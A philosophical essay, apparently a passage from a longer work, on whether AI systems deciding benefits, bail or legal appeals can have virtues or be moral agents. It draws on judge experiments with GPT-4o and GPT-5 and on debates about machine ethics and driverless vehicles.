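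Okamoto agrees that robots cannot have human virtues, but he thinks they can have "virtual virtues". These are traits that make a robot excellent and serve the well-being of the people around it, not its own. Since part of a social robot's job is to treat people well, being good at the job can also be ethically desirable. Okamoto thinks a robot soldier's courage still counts as courage, even if it is only clockwork courage.

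This reply to the hammer example is not quite convincing, because a life jacket also exists for the sake of people's well-being, and an excellent one is not virtuous. Okamoto's appeal to the unity of the virtues, the idea that someone with genuine virtue will act well in almost any situation, is more convincing. Shooting accurately does not make a soldier virtuous, because accuracy is an excellence for a single purpose. A robot with virtual virtues would need a general capacity for good judgment, even if its owners used it for only one task. A program that can only decide benefit claims lacks this capacity, however accurate it is.

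Okamoto also responds to Ryan Tonkens, who imagined a robot clown that is kind to its audience and generous to its colleagues but is not free to resign. If the clown is virtuous in the way people are, keeping it in the job looks like slavery. Okamoto replies that virtual virtues do not aim at the robot's own happiness, so building a robot for a purpose does not wrong it. But this makes the robot's virtues more like the qualities of a useful tool, because they have less to do with any life of its own.

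A reliable system may well have virtues in Driver's sense, though it has none in Aristotle's. But Driver's sense adds little to the argument from better outcomes, because if a virtue is just a trait with systematically good effects, calling the system virtuous only repeats the claim that its outcomes are good. The office would learn something new only if virtue in Aristotle's more demanding sense made decisions better. Practical wisdom might improve decisions in cases that no rule covers, and a firm character might improve them by keeping them steady when circumstances change.

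### Cases that no rule foresaw

The philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone drafts rules for kindness, a kind person will eventually find a case where following them mechanically seems clearly wrong. If she can see this, her knowledge of kindness goes beyond the rules.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) apply this view to the military. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy combatants whom soldiers may legitimately attack, yet miss something about the situation that casts doubt on whether they should attack. Wood and Rebera think people can notice such things but machines cannot. They say that if this human ability could be codified, engineers could code it into the system, and probably would.

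This does not follow for systems that learn. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a friend's face, but engineers have trained machines to recognize faces from examples. Morality might likewise be learnable from cases even if it can't be codified. Some of the researchers whom Constantinescu and Crisp criticize propose this, and compare machine learning with Aristotle's view that people become virtuous through practice. Constantinescu and Crisp reply that this is mere training, like using rewards to change a dog's behaviour. They may be right about what happens inside the machine, but it could still reach the right decision in a case its designers never imagined.

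Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so their laws go wrong in some cases. Aristotle called the correction of these errors equity. An equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

Suppose that the benefits office must refuse any claim that arrives more than 30 days after an injury, and that one claimant spent those 30 days in a coma. The rule exists because old claims are hard to check, but the hospital's records make this one easy, so an equitable official would pay her.

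However, officials who are free to depart from the rule will sometimes do so when they should not. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 100 of the year's 10,000 claims. A program that applies it rigidly makes 100 errors. The officials correct 60 of these, which leaves 40. But if they also depart from the rule in 1 percent of the 9,900 claims it gets right, they add 99 errors, for a total of 139. To do better than the program, they must wrongly depart from the rule in fewer than 60 of those 9,900 claims, or about 0.6 percent.

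In general, if the rule misfires in *m* of *N* claims, discretion reduces errors when *hm* > *f*(*N* − *m*), where *h* is the share of misfires that officials correct and *f* is the share of ordinary claims in which they wrongly depart from the rule. If each misfire is five times as bad as an ordinary error, the left side becomes 5*hm*, and discretion reduces the total harm as long as *f* is below about 3 percent.

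McDowell's view implies that *m* is greater than zero for any set of rules. To conclude that people should decide the claims, we would also need to know how often the rules give the wrong result, how much harm those errors do, and how well real officials can tell those cases from the others.

### Steadiness when circumstances change

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argues that some goods depend on what people would do in other circumstances as well as on what they do. An official might always have told claimants the truth, but only because a lie has never been convenient. On Pettit's view, the claimants have received true answers but have not enjoyed the good of her honesty, which requires that she would also have told them the truth if it had been awkward for her. He says similar things about friendship and respect. A virtue, on this account, is a disposition that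 secures some benefit across a range of possible circumstances.

This suggests a practical reason to want virtuous officials. Circumstances change, and an official who is fair only when she is in a good mood will eventually be unfair, even if her record so far is perfect. An office that ranks its options by their expected outcomes should already account for this risk. But Pettit thinks robustness matters beyond its effect on expected outcomes. He would say claimants lack something even if the official's good mood lasts until she retires.

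Machines have some advantages over human decision-makers. Constantinescu and Crisp grant that AI systems are never moody and do not want revenge. A program will not refuse a borderline claim out of bad temper, as an official might after an argument at breakfast.

But programs can be inconsistent in ways that people are not. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an experiment by a researcher, Chen, in which telling an AI model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer to a question about tomatoes. According to the article, the same commercial model might also answer the same question differently a few months later. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that language models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from human judgments.

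Being unmoved is not always good, either. A fair official ignores a claimant's accent but takes her coma into account. If a program treats two claimants identically, we cannot tell whether its output is commendably consistent or omits something important until we know whether the difference between them mattered. This problem affects the best-known comparisons of language models with judges.

### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

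In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had asked US federal judges to decide in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. The appeal was based on a real case from an international war-crimes tribunal. The judges had 55 minutes and read invented briefs about one easily understood legal issue.

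Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Posner and Saran count 31 judges and Spamann and Klöhn count 32, so about eight judges saw each version.

| Decision-maker | Influence of precedent | Influence of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detectable | Strong |
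| Law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than who the defendant was. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and other considerations of law and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. The effect of sympathy was large, but with so few judges, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

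GPT-4o did the opposite. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, the model followed precedent in over 90 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for a group of law students. Posner and Saran then tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning it applied the law and ignored everything else.

Ignoring a sympathetic defendant is not good evidence that a decision-maker lacks virtue. GPT-4o did this, but the law students, who are presumably capable of compassion, decided in much the same way. Such decisions may only reflect a belief that judges are supposed to apply the law or, in the model's case, a learned pattern of deciding as if they are.

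Posner similarly traced the model's behaviour to its training on the "official story" of law, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on his April 16 lecture. That story consists of the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out the judges' underlying motives.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a more technical problem. They took the case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit about a car accident.

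The judges had to imagine they sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Some had to use a fixed rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to use an open standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. This produced eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each.

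Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. GPT-5 made no legal errors in any version, while a reported 52 percent of the judges, or about 32 of the 61, reached the legally correct decision.

The judges were not necessarily guessing, even though tossing a coin to choose between the two states would score about 50 percent. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), the researchers say that judges who were supposed to use the open standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead. If the rule and the standard pointed to different states, a judge who always went by the place of the accident would be right in every version with the rule and wrong in every version with the standard. She would score about 50 percent despite being perfectly consistent.

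In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the law required the cap in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation out of concern for injured people would also be right half the time. The 52 percent figure is therefore compatible with this concern, with guesswork, and with a preference for simple rules, and it probably reflects some mixture of them.

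Posner and Saran use "error", as Klerman and Spamann did, for any departure from the law, and they acknowledge that a judge who applies an open standard may be using discretion that the standard gives her. This caveat matters less for the fixed rule, which leaves little discretion.

### Whether the departures were equity or bias

Posner and Saran side with the judges in their first paper. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad moral or social results. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this remark with approval. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

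The argument from the students is weak. Experienced judges are surely better than students overall, but not necessarily in every respect in which they differ. Being swayed by a sympathetic defendant could be part of what judges learn from experience, or a bad habit they pick up along the way.

Kieffaber (2026) argues that anyone who rejects a predictable AI judge must give up formalism in favor of moral judgment. That may be true, but moral judgment can also be wrong, and someone who favors it still has to ask whether these judges exercised it well.

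In the war-crimes case, the judges' departures do not look much like equity. An equitable judge corrects a rule that is too general to account for something in the case, and she can usually say what that is. The judges in this experiment did not mention the defendant's characteristics, and whether a man is guilty of a war crime does not normally depend on how sympathetic he is. Still, the judges may have had moral reasons that they thought did not belong in a written opinion. Posner stresses that judges' public justifications often differ from how they make their decisions. The evidence points towards bias, but not conclusively.

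The car accident is harder to interpret. Since sympathy had no detectable effect, the judges were probably not favoring whichever party they liked. Some may have thought it unfair for an injured person to lose part of her compensation because of which state's law happened to apply, which would be a recognizable appeal to equity. But Klerman's *Bias in Choice of Law* treats a tendency to favor plaintiffs as a bias, and reports some evidence of it in both state and federal courts. An award of full damages could fit either description. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the cap was unjust, or gave the wrong result in this case, and we can't determine that by counting decisions.

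In the terms used for the benefits office, the experiments measure how often people depart from the law but do not separate *h* from *f*. Researchers could try to separate them by mixing cases in which following the rule plainly defeats its purpose, as it does for the claimant in the coma, with cases that differ only in something irrelevant, like an accent. They would classify all the cases before anyone decided them. A decision-maker with practical wisdom would depart from the rule for the coma but not for the accent. If each judge decided several versions, the researchers could also see whether individual judges were consistent, which they cannot see when each judge decides only one case.

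Court records provide limited evidence on this question. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of bail rulings in Harris County, Texas, that no good simple model of the judge could predict. Every ruling in the sample involved errors in the data, charges from outside the county, or case details that judges had mentioned but the data left out. Judges who respond to such details may be exercising practical wisdom, although the study does not show that the details justified the rulings.

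Posner and Saran report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, followed the law without fail, but that some other models departed from it as the judges had. They think that the models are moving towards this formalism, and they leave open whether it makes them better judges or worse.

Newer models have been tested on more general legal tasks. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 88.56 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon is close behind. These scores do not show how either model would decide a case involving a sympathetic war criminal or a cap on damages. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either judge experiment with models this recent, and a rerun would test for equity only if someone added a case like the coma case.

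## Whether such systems are moral agents, and whether that matters

A person can lack virtue and still be a moral agent. A judge who jails people out of spite is unjust, but she could have acted for better reasons, and others can hold her accountable. So even if no program has virtues in Aristotle's sense, some programs might be moral agents.

Suppose a court is considering two systems for deciding bail. One is a formula that adds two points for each missed court date and one for each pending charge, and detains anyone who reaches five. The other is an assistant built as a language-model agent, a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. It reads the file, plans what to check, requests missing records, and writes a decision that gives moral reasons. It might release a man because jailing him would leave his disabled brother without care.

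### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set conditions for agency that do not require a mind. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). On their account, a moral agent is an agent whose actions can do good or evil. It needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, and animals and organizations can qualify.

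Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, which is roughly the features an observer chooses to look at. The formula responds to each file, but it does nothing between files and its points never change, so it is not an agent. If engineers revised the points every year, an observer who saw only files going in and decisions coming out might think the formula was changing its own rules. But it would still do nothing until a clerk entered the next file.

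The assistant comes closer to Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent. Once a clerk has started it, it takes many steps without further prompting. An engineer who looks at its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its responses, may see nothing change from one case to the next. But if the assistant keeps notes on past cases and consults them, an observer who looks only at its behaviour will see its rules change, and at that level it meets the definition.

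In a passage quoted by Véliz (2021) in *Moral zombies*, Floridi and Sanders say that an agent need only be the source of a good or evil action to be morally accountable for it. To be responsible as well, it would need the right intentional states. Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. She also points out that tornadoes operate without human help. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

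The disagreement is partly about words. As defined here, a moral agent must act for moral reasons, and someone can deny that the assistant does this while accepting that it is a source of good and evil.

The looser definition would not help anyone choose between systems either. Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold rules out refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it, then a claims program that makes 500 wrongful refusals and a human office that makes 800 are both evil.

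### Whether a moral agent has to feel

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves just like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends but never feel compassion or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms could not be either, since they resemble such zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

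Véliz's main argument is that acting for a moral reason requires caring about something, and caring requires feeling. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like, and this helps to stop us. A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy groceries, but it would be following an instruction. Her aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz says that for a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers showing their importance.

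This describes the formula almost exactly. Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, which is also true of the formula. A defendant who missed two court dates because he was in hospital still gets four points.

It is less clearly true of the assistant. The defendant's lawyer could tell it about the hospital, and it might change its decision. Véliz could reply that the lawyer's message is only another input and that the assistant does not feel moved by it. But then the argument rests entirely on feeling, since the assistant does in some sense respond to what the lawyer says.

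Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that moral agency requires feeling, but she keeps a stricter standard for it than Floridi and Sanders do. She requires that moral agents be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible, and she asks whether something without consciousness could have the capacities this requires.

One of these is the capacity to act, which on the standard theory involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these need not be conscious experiences. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing.

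A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and pain is perhaps the hardest one for Semler to explain. She argues that we think about other people's pain without feeling it. Someone who knew everything about pain except how it feels would still know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. She thinks this knowledge is enough to work out one's obligations.

Responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and deciding differently when the reasons differ. Moral understanding goes further, and Semler describes it using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. The list includes explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case, but it does not include experience.

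Véliz accepts that we need not have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour. But she thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler doubts that this minimal experience is what gives us moral understanding. Someone who has been sad does not know from that what depression is like, and we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering.

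These examples show that people can understand suffering very unlike their own, but everyone in them is conscious, so they do not show that something with no experiences could understand suffering. Semler admits this and calls her claim "to some extent, speculative", because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

The deeper disagreement is about desire. Semler treats a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, so her agent can want other people to be well off without feeling anything. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that moral motivation comes from sentiment, and she holds that nothing can matter to a being without feelings. Both philosophers discuss psychopaths, but the example does not settle the disagreement. Véliz thinks psychopaths' lack of moral emotion makes them less than full moral agents despite their intelligence. Semler replies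 that they may be moral agents, but bad ones, or that other defects in how they govern themselves may explain their behaviour.

Véliz also has a practical reason for denying that algorithms are moral agents, since the people who design and use them might otherwise escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it is not evidence about what the assistant can do. A court could also blame the assistant's designers for a bad decision even if the assistant were an agent.

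On Semler's account, the formula is clearly not a moral agent. She excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, and the formula has nothing like a belief that jail harms people. The assistant is a harder case. She does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts, even when they use moral words accurately, and she expects that giving them the capacities she describes will be difficult.

The court could check for some of these capacities by editing the file. Removing the disabled brother should make the assistant more likely to favor detention, while changing only the man's name should leave its decision and reasons the same. If the assistant failed many such checks, it would not be deciding for the reasons it wrote down. If it passed, it would have at least part of what Semler requires, but Véliz would still want to know whether it felt anything.

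### Whether a language model chooses

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues against the agency of language models from how they produce text. At each step, a model gives every candidate token (a word or part of a word) a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the score of token *i* is *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws a token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

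Suppose that "release" has a score of 2, "detain" has a score of 1, and no other token is possible. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "release" is about 73 percent. If the court ran the assistant on the man's file 100 times, the assistant would output "detain" about 27 times. At a temperature of 0.5, it would output "detain" about 12 times.

Keshet is surely right that this variation is not free choice. A judge who decided bail by rolling dice would not be exercising her judgment. But engineers can remove the randomness by having the program always take the most probable token, and then it would release the man every time. Keshet would not regard this version as choosing either, so his case has to depend on how the model arrives at the scores.

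Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. To do this, the agent must recognize its actions as its own, and its thoughts must be about things in a way that means something to the agent itself. He calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, but it isn't mistaken about the temperature. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical patterns among tokens without access to what the tokens refer to. He thinks the objection also applies to models that process images and sound, because their connection to the world remains limited.

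He applies the same argument to reasoning models, which write intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers before giving one. He says that picking the most common or most consistent candidate is still statistical selection rather than weighing reasons. A model may also generate the claim that people ought to keep promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding.

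On this account, the formula has even less claim to agency, since its points mean nothing to it and it does not even appear to make commitments. The argument is less secure for the assistant. Keshet writes that there is no evidence that a model's outputs mean anything to it, but his conclusion requires that they mean nothing to it. Statistical selection also may not rule out responding to reasons. If the assistant's probabilities shift in the right direction whenever the moral facts change, a statistical process is doing at least some of what we call weighing reasons.

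Keshet describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or completed tasks. This weakens the claim that a model's outputs reflect only patterns of language use, though a reward does not by itself make the outputs meaningful to the model.

The point about promises may be the most telling. When we hold people to account, we assume that they are still there to answer for what they did, and can stand by the decision or take it back. The assistant might defend its decision one day and condemn it the next in response to a differently worded question, and the company that runs it might then replace the model. Even if the assistant can act for moral reasons, it is doubtful that it can meet this part of the definition of a moral agent.

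The formula is not a moral agent on any of the four accounts, so the label "non-agential" is secure for it. For the assistant, the label is a reasonable working assumption. The assistant's fluent moral reasoning is weak evidence against the label by itself, because people readily see minds in language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this tendency to seeing faces in clouds. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The term fits the assistant well, though someone who accepts Semler's account could reasonably think that it will no longer fit a future assistant.

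### Moral competence

Moral competence here means the ability to reach the right verdict. Either moral competence or moral agency can occur without the other. A well-meaning judge who misunderstands the evidence is a moral agent who gets the case wrong. A printed list of correct answers gives the right verdict in every case it covers without being an agent of any kind.

A court can measure a system's competence without settling whether the system is an agent. It could take 1,000 past cases, have a panel agree on the right decision in each, and count how often the system decides the same way. The count would not depend on whether the system felt or understood anything. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs to be correct or appropriate even though the model is not responsible for them.

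The result would be only as good as the panel's answers. Experts could agree fairly easily on whether someone was entitled to a benefit, but they might never agree on how much risk to the public justifies jailing a man who cares for his brother. In such cases the court would measure agreement with the panel.

The court would also get a better test from new cases, because the printed list fails as soon as one arrives. Véliz expects algorithms to do badly on new cases because they follow proxies for moral reasons rather than the reasons themselves. For example, a system told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but McDowell's point that no set of rules is complete would still apply.

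This is a prediction about competence, and it could be false. If the assistant handled unfamiliar cases as well as good judges do, Véliz would have to give up the claim that only sentient beings can respond adequately to ethical problems, though she could still deny that the assistant was a moral agent. Semler would give the same result more weight, since drawing the right conclusion in new cases is one of the abilities she counts as moral understanding. So passing a test of competence can be evidence of agency, but its strength depends on which theory of agency one already accepts.

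Bad results don't settle whether a system is a moral agent either. Keshet cites Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. That is a reason not to let the models make such decisions, but people have cognitive biases too and are still moral agents.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Researchers in machine ethics try to build systems that reason about right and wrong. They often call these systems artificial moral agents, though most of them intend less than the name suggests. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) uses the term for robots that reason morally, beyond matters of safety, without real-time human input. A robot could do this without being conscious or responsible, so the dispute over whether to build such robots is mostly about how to make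 machines competent.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that we should build safe, reliable machines instead. An automatic lift door could crush someone, so engineers added a sensor rather than a capacity for moral reasoning. If a complex machine is unpredictable, people can restrict where they use it. The designers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this is not a concern because the program can do nothing else.

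They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, helps with matters of life and death, but the human operator makes the decisions.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a false choice between safety and morality. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But a driverless car that cannot stop in time may have to hit either one person or several, and a requirement to be safe does not settle whom it should protect. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses her medicine and a care robot must either respect her choice or press her to take it. And a robot that is safe only in the sense of not causing harm would not rescue someone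 who fell into a river. They conclude that the machine must make a moral judgment itself when there is no time to ask a person.

These cases show that someone has to make a moral judgment, though not necessarily the machine. The car's manufacturer could decide in advance that the car should always brake in its lane, or always steer towards fewer people. Formosa and Ryan count a car that follows the second rule as a simple artificial moral agent, because it represents an ethical principle and applies it to new situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that the manufacturer made the moral judgment. The care robot is a better example for Formosa and Ryan, because patients refuse medicine for so many reasons that no manufacturer could decide every case in advance.

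In bail decisions, the distinction between a situation and a role matters more than whether the system reasons about ethics. If a judge reads the formula's score and then decides, the formula is like Corti. If the score alone determines who goes to jail, the formula has a moral role, although it does no moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. That moratorium might cover the assistant if it were a robot, but it would not stop a court from giving the formula the same power.

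They also doubt that better moral reasoning would justify using a machine, because people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that this is a reason to be careful about how many decisions we hand over, and which ones. A single system in a laboratory would not make anyone worse at ethics, but the risk would be greater in a court that gave all its bail decisions to a program, especially if it expected its judges to correct the program's mistakes later.

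### Behdadi and Munthe's proposal

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, suggest giving up the theoretical debate about what moral agency requires and whether machines have it. They consider the debate "conceptually confused and practically inert", and too focused on the opposition between standard and functionalist accounts. They would instead ask how, and how far, we should include artificial systems in human practices that normally assume participants are morally responsible agents.

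A court following this approach could consider each practice separately and reach different answers, without ever deciding whether the assistant is a moral agent. The assistant should probably explain its decisions to defendants if the explanations help them to appeal. It should promise a defendant that his case will get another look next week only if some person or institution will make sure that this happens. The court might also ask whether to punish the assistant for a bad decision. Véliz argues that locking up a robot would be mere staging, because losing its freedom is no punishment for something that does not value freedom.

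Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying. She says we ask whether AI systems are moral agents because we need to know who should take responsibility for what they do. Behdadi and Munthe also want to answer practical questions of this kind, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Unlike Véliz, they do not think we have to settle the question of agency first.

The older questions still matter in some cases. The objection to punishing the assistant depends on whether it can value anything, and Véliz and Semler disagree about this. But a court does not need to know the answer to decide whether the assistant should explain its decisions, and the same is true of many of the court's other choices.

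### The effect on the argument from better outcomes

If the formula and the assistant would make exactly the same decisions, learning that the assistant was a moral agent would not change the figures for crime and detention. Agency therefore does not affect premise 2, the claim that the system has better outcomes than the people it would replace. If Véliz is right that systems without feeling go wrong in unfamiliar cases, those mistakes should appear in the record, and the court can count them without a theory of sentience.

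A system that could suffer would complicate this, because its suffering would be one of the outcomes. But that suffering would count because the system was conscious, not because it was a moral agent. Semler points out that an agent without consciousness might have no moral claims of its own.

Agency matters to premise 3, which says that nothing else outweighs the better outcomes. A critic who objects to the formula because no moral agent makes the decision needs to explain what is lost, such as a person who can answer for the decision or a decision made for the right reasons. Semler similarly asks those who would bar non-conscious robot judges from sentencing why consciousness matters there.

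If the assistant were a moral agent, this objection might not apply, but another might. Formosa and Ryan think that a machine with consciousness, intentionality and free will would deserve rights similar to ours, and that treating it as a slave would be immoral. The court would then have to ask whether the assistant was willing to decide bail, and let it stop if it was not.

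## Whether constraints on agents apply to systems without agency

A constraint, such as the rule against killing one patient to save five, is a rule for agents who can understand and obey it. Some philosophers infer that constraints do not apply to systems without agency, and that we should judge what such a system does only by its consequences.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue for this in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", a chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. In a review of the book, The Philosophers' Magazine reports their view that robot ethics ought to be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, discuss parts of the chapter in more detail. Reconstructed from the review and this discussion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

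1. Only moral agents are subject to constraints.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So no constraint counts against a robot's producing the best outcome.
4. Where no constraint applies, only the outcome is left to judge.
5. So we should judge what robots do by its consequences.

The chapter's reason for step 2 is that robots lack the conscious experience that moral agency requires. Semler would dispute this reason but could accept step 2 for existing machines.

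Step 4 needs some support, because ordinary morality differs from consequentialism in what it permits as well as what it forbids. A woman may refuse to give up her life to save five strangers, and a father may save his own child first. But Francis and Karhu point out that today's machines, such as driverless vans, have no welfare to protect and no special obligations to anyone. Apart from the complaint that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it is hard to see what could justify its producing a worse outcome.

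According to the review, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves add that even if no constraint applies to such robots, it does not follow that people may create them, because people are moral agents. A company could therefore do wrong by building one.

### What an avalanche should do

It is odd to say that a robot should do anything if it has no duties. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, two of the chapter's three co-authors conceded that asking what a driverless car should do might seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do. They suggested it might be more precise to ask which movement of the car would have the morally better outcome, or what its programmers should have designed it to do.

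The question of which outcome would be better can have a different answer from the question of what the programmers should have done. We can ask the first even about an avalanche, since it would be better for the snow to slide down the empty side of the mountain. But the second is about human acts, and constraints apply to those. The argument above shows at most that constraints are irrelevant to which outcome is better.

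People sometimes say that machines ought to do things. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, because one that doesn't is defective. Francis and Karhu reply that an autonomous weapon ought, in this sense, to fire whenever an authorized soldier tells it to, even at an innocent civilian. Their reply is like Geach's point that something can be good of its kind without being morally good, and this sense of "ought" gives programmers no moral guidance.

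Knowing which outcome is best is not enough to build a system that brings it about. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that people will have serious difficulty programming AI to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the AI is conscious.

### The van and the pavement

An empty driverless van comes round a bend and detects five people crossing the road. It cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, it will kill all five, but if it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill one person standing there.

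Whether a human driver may swerve is not obvious. Many people think that one may turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and swerving may seem similar. But Francis and Karhu note that both Foot and Thomson thought it wrong to release a gas that would save five patients if fumes from the machine would kill a healthy person in another room. If the driver may swerve, no constraint rules out the best outcome and the case is easy. To test the argument, I will assume that she may not.

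If a rockfall hits a ledge and kills one hiker instead of five, nobody wrongs the hiker and no constraint applies. One could describe the van's swerve the same way, since no person is choosing anything at the moment of the crash. But this description leaves out that somebody put the van on the road and decided what it would do on meeting pedestrians, whereas nobody sets rules for falling rocks.

One could instead describe the swerve as something the designer did in advance. This description is most natural when the designer knows who the victim will be. If an engineer programs a drone on Monday to kill her neighbour on Tuesday, she kills him, even if she is asleep at the time. If the swerve is likewise the designer's act, the constraint against killing applies to her in full, and she must program the van to brake in its lane.

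Francis and Karhu call the general principle behind this description the Reduction to Acts Thesis. It holds that we may program a machine to do something in a certain situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. They argue that the thesis is false because programming the van to swerve gives it a disposition rather than causing a single swerve. The van may meet five people in the road several times, or never. It can be right to create a disposition even when it would be wrong to perform the act itself.

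For example, Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any kidnapping with overwhelming force, killing the hostages along with the kidnappers. If everyone knows this, there may be no kidnappings. It may then be permissible to program the robots this way, though it would be wrong to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. In the van case, publicity might make things worse, because groups might cross more carelessly if they knew vans would swerve to avoid them.

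Perhaps programming a machine is comparable to acquiring a disposition ourselves. Francis and Karhu take this suggestion seriously but have doubts about it. Becoming disposed to act immorally may be bad for a person, even if she never acts on that disposition, but nothing similar is true of a van.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will be hit

The swerve also looks different if we describe it as the result of a policy the company chose before anyone knew who would be in the road and who on the pavement. Francis and Karhu defend such policies with a medical example. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will take one of three equally likely forms. Each form kills two of the patients and spares the third. With a drug, the two recover and the third dies.

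Once doctors know the form, giving the drug means knowingly killing one patient who would have lived in order to save two. Francis and Karhu think most people would balk at this. But suppose the doctors must irreversibly decide now whether a robot will give the drug later. Programming the robot to give it reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and Francis and Karhu think this is permissible.

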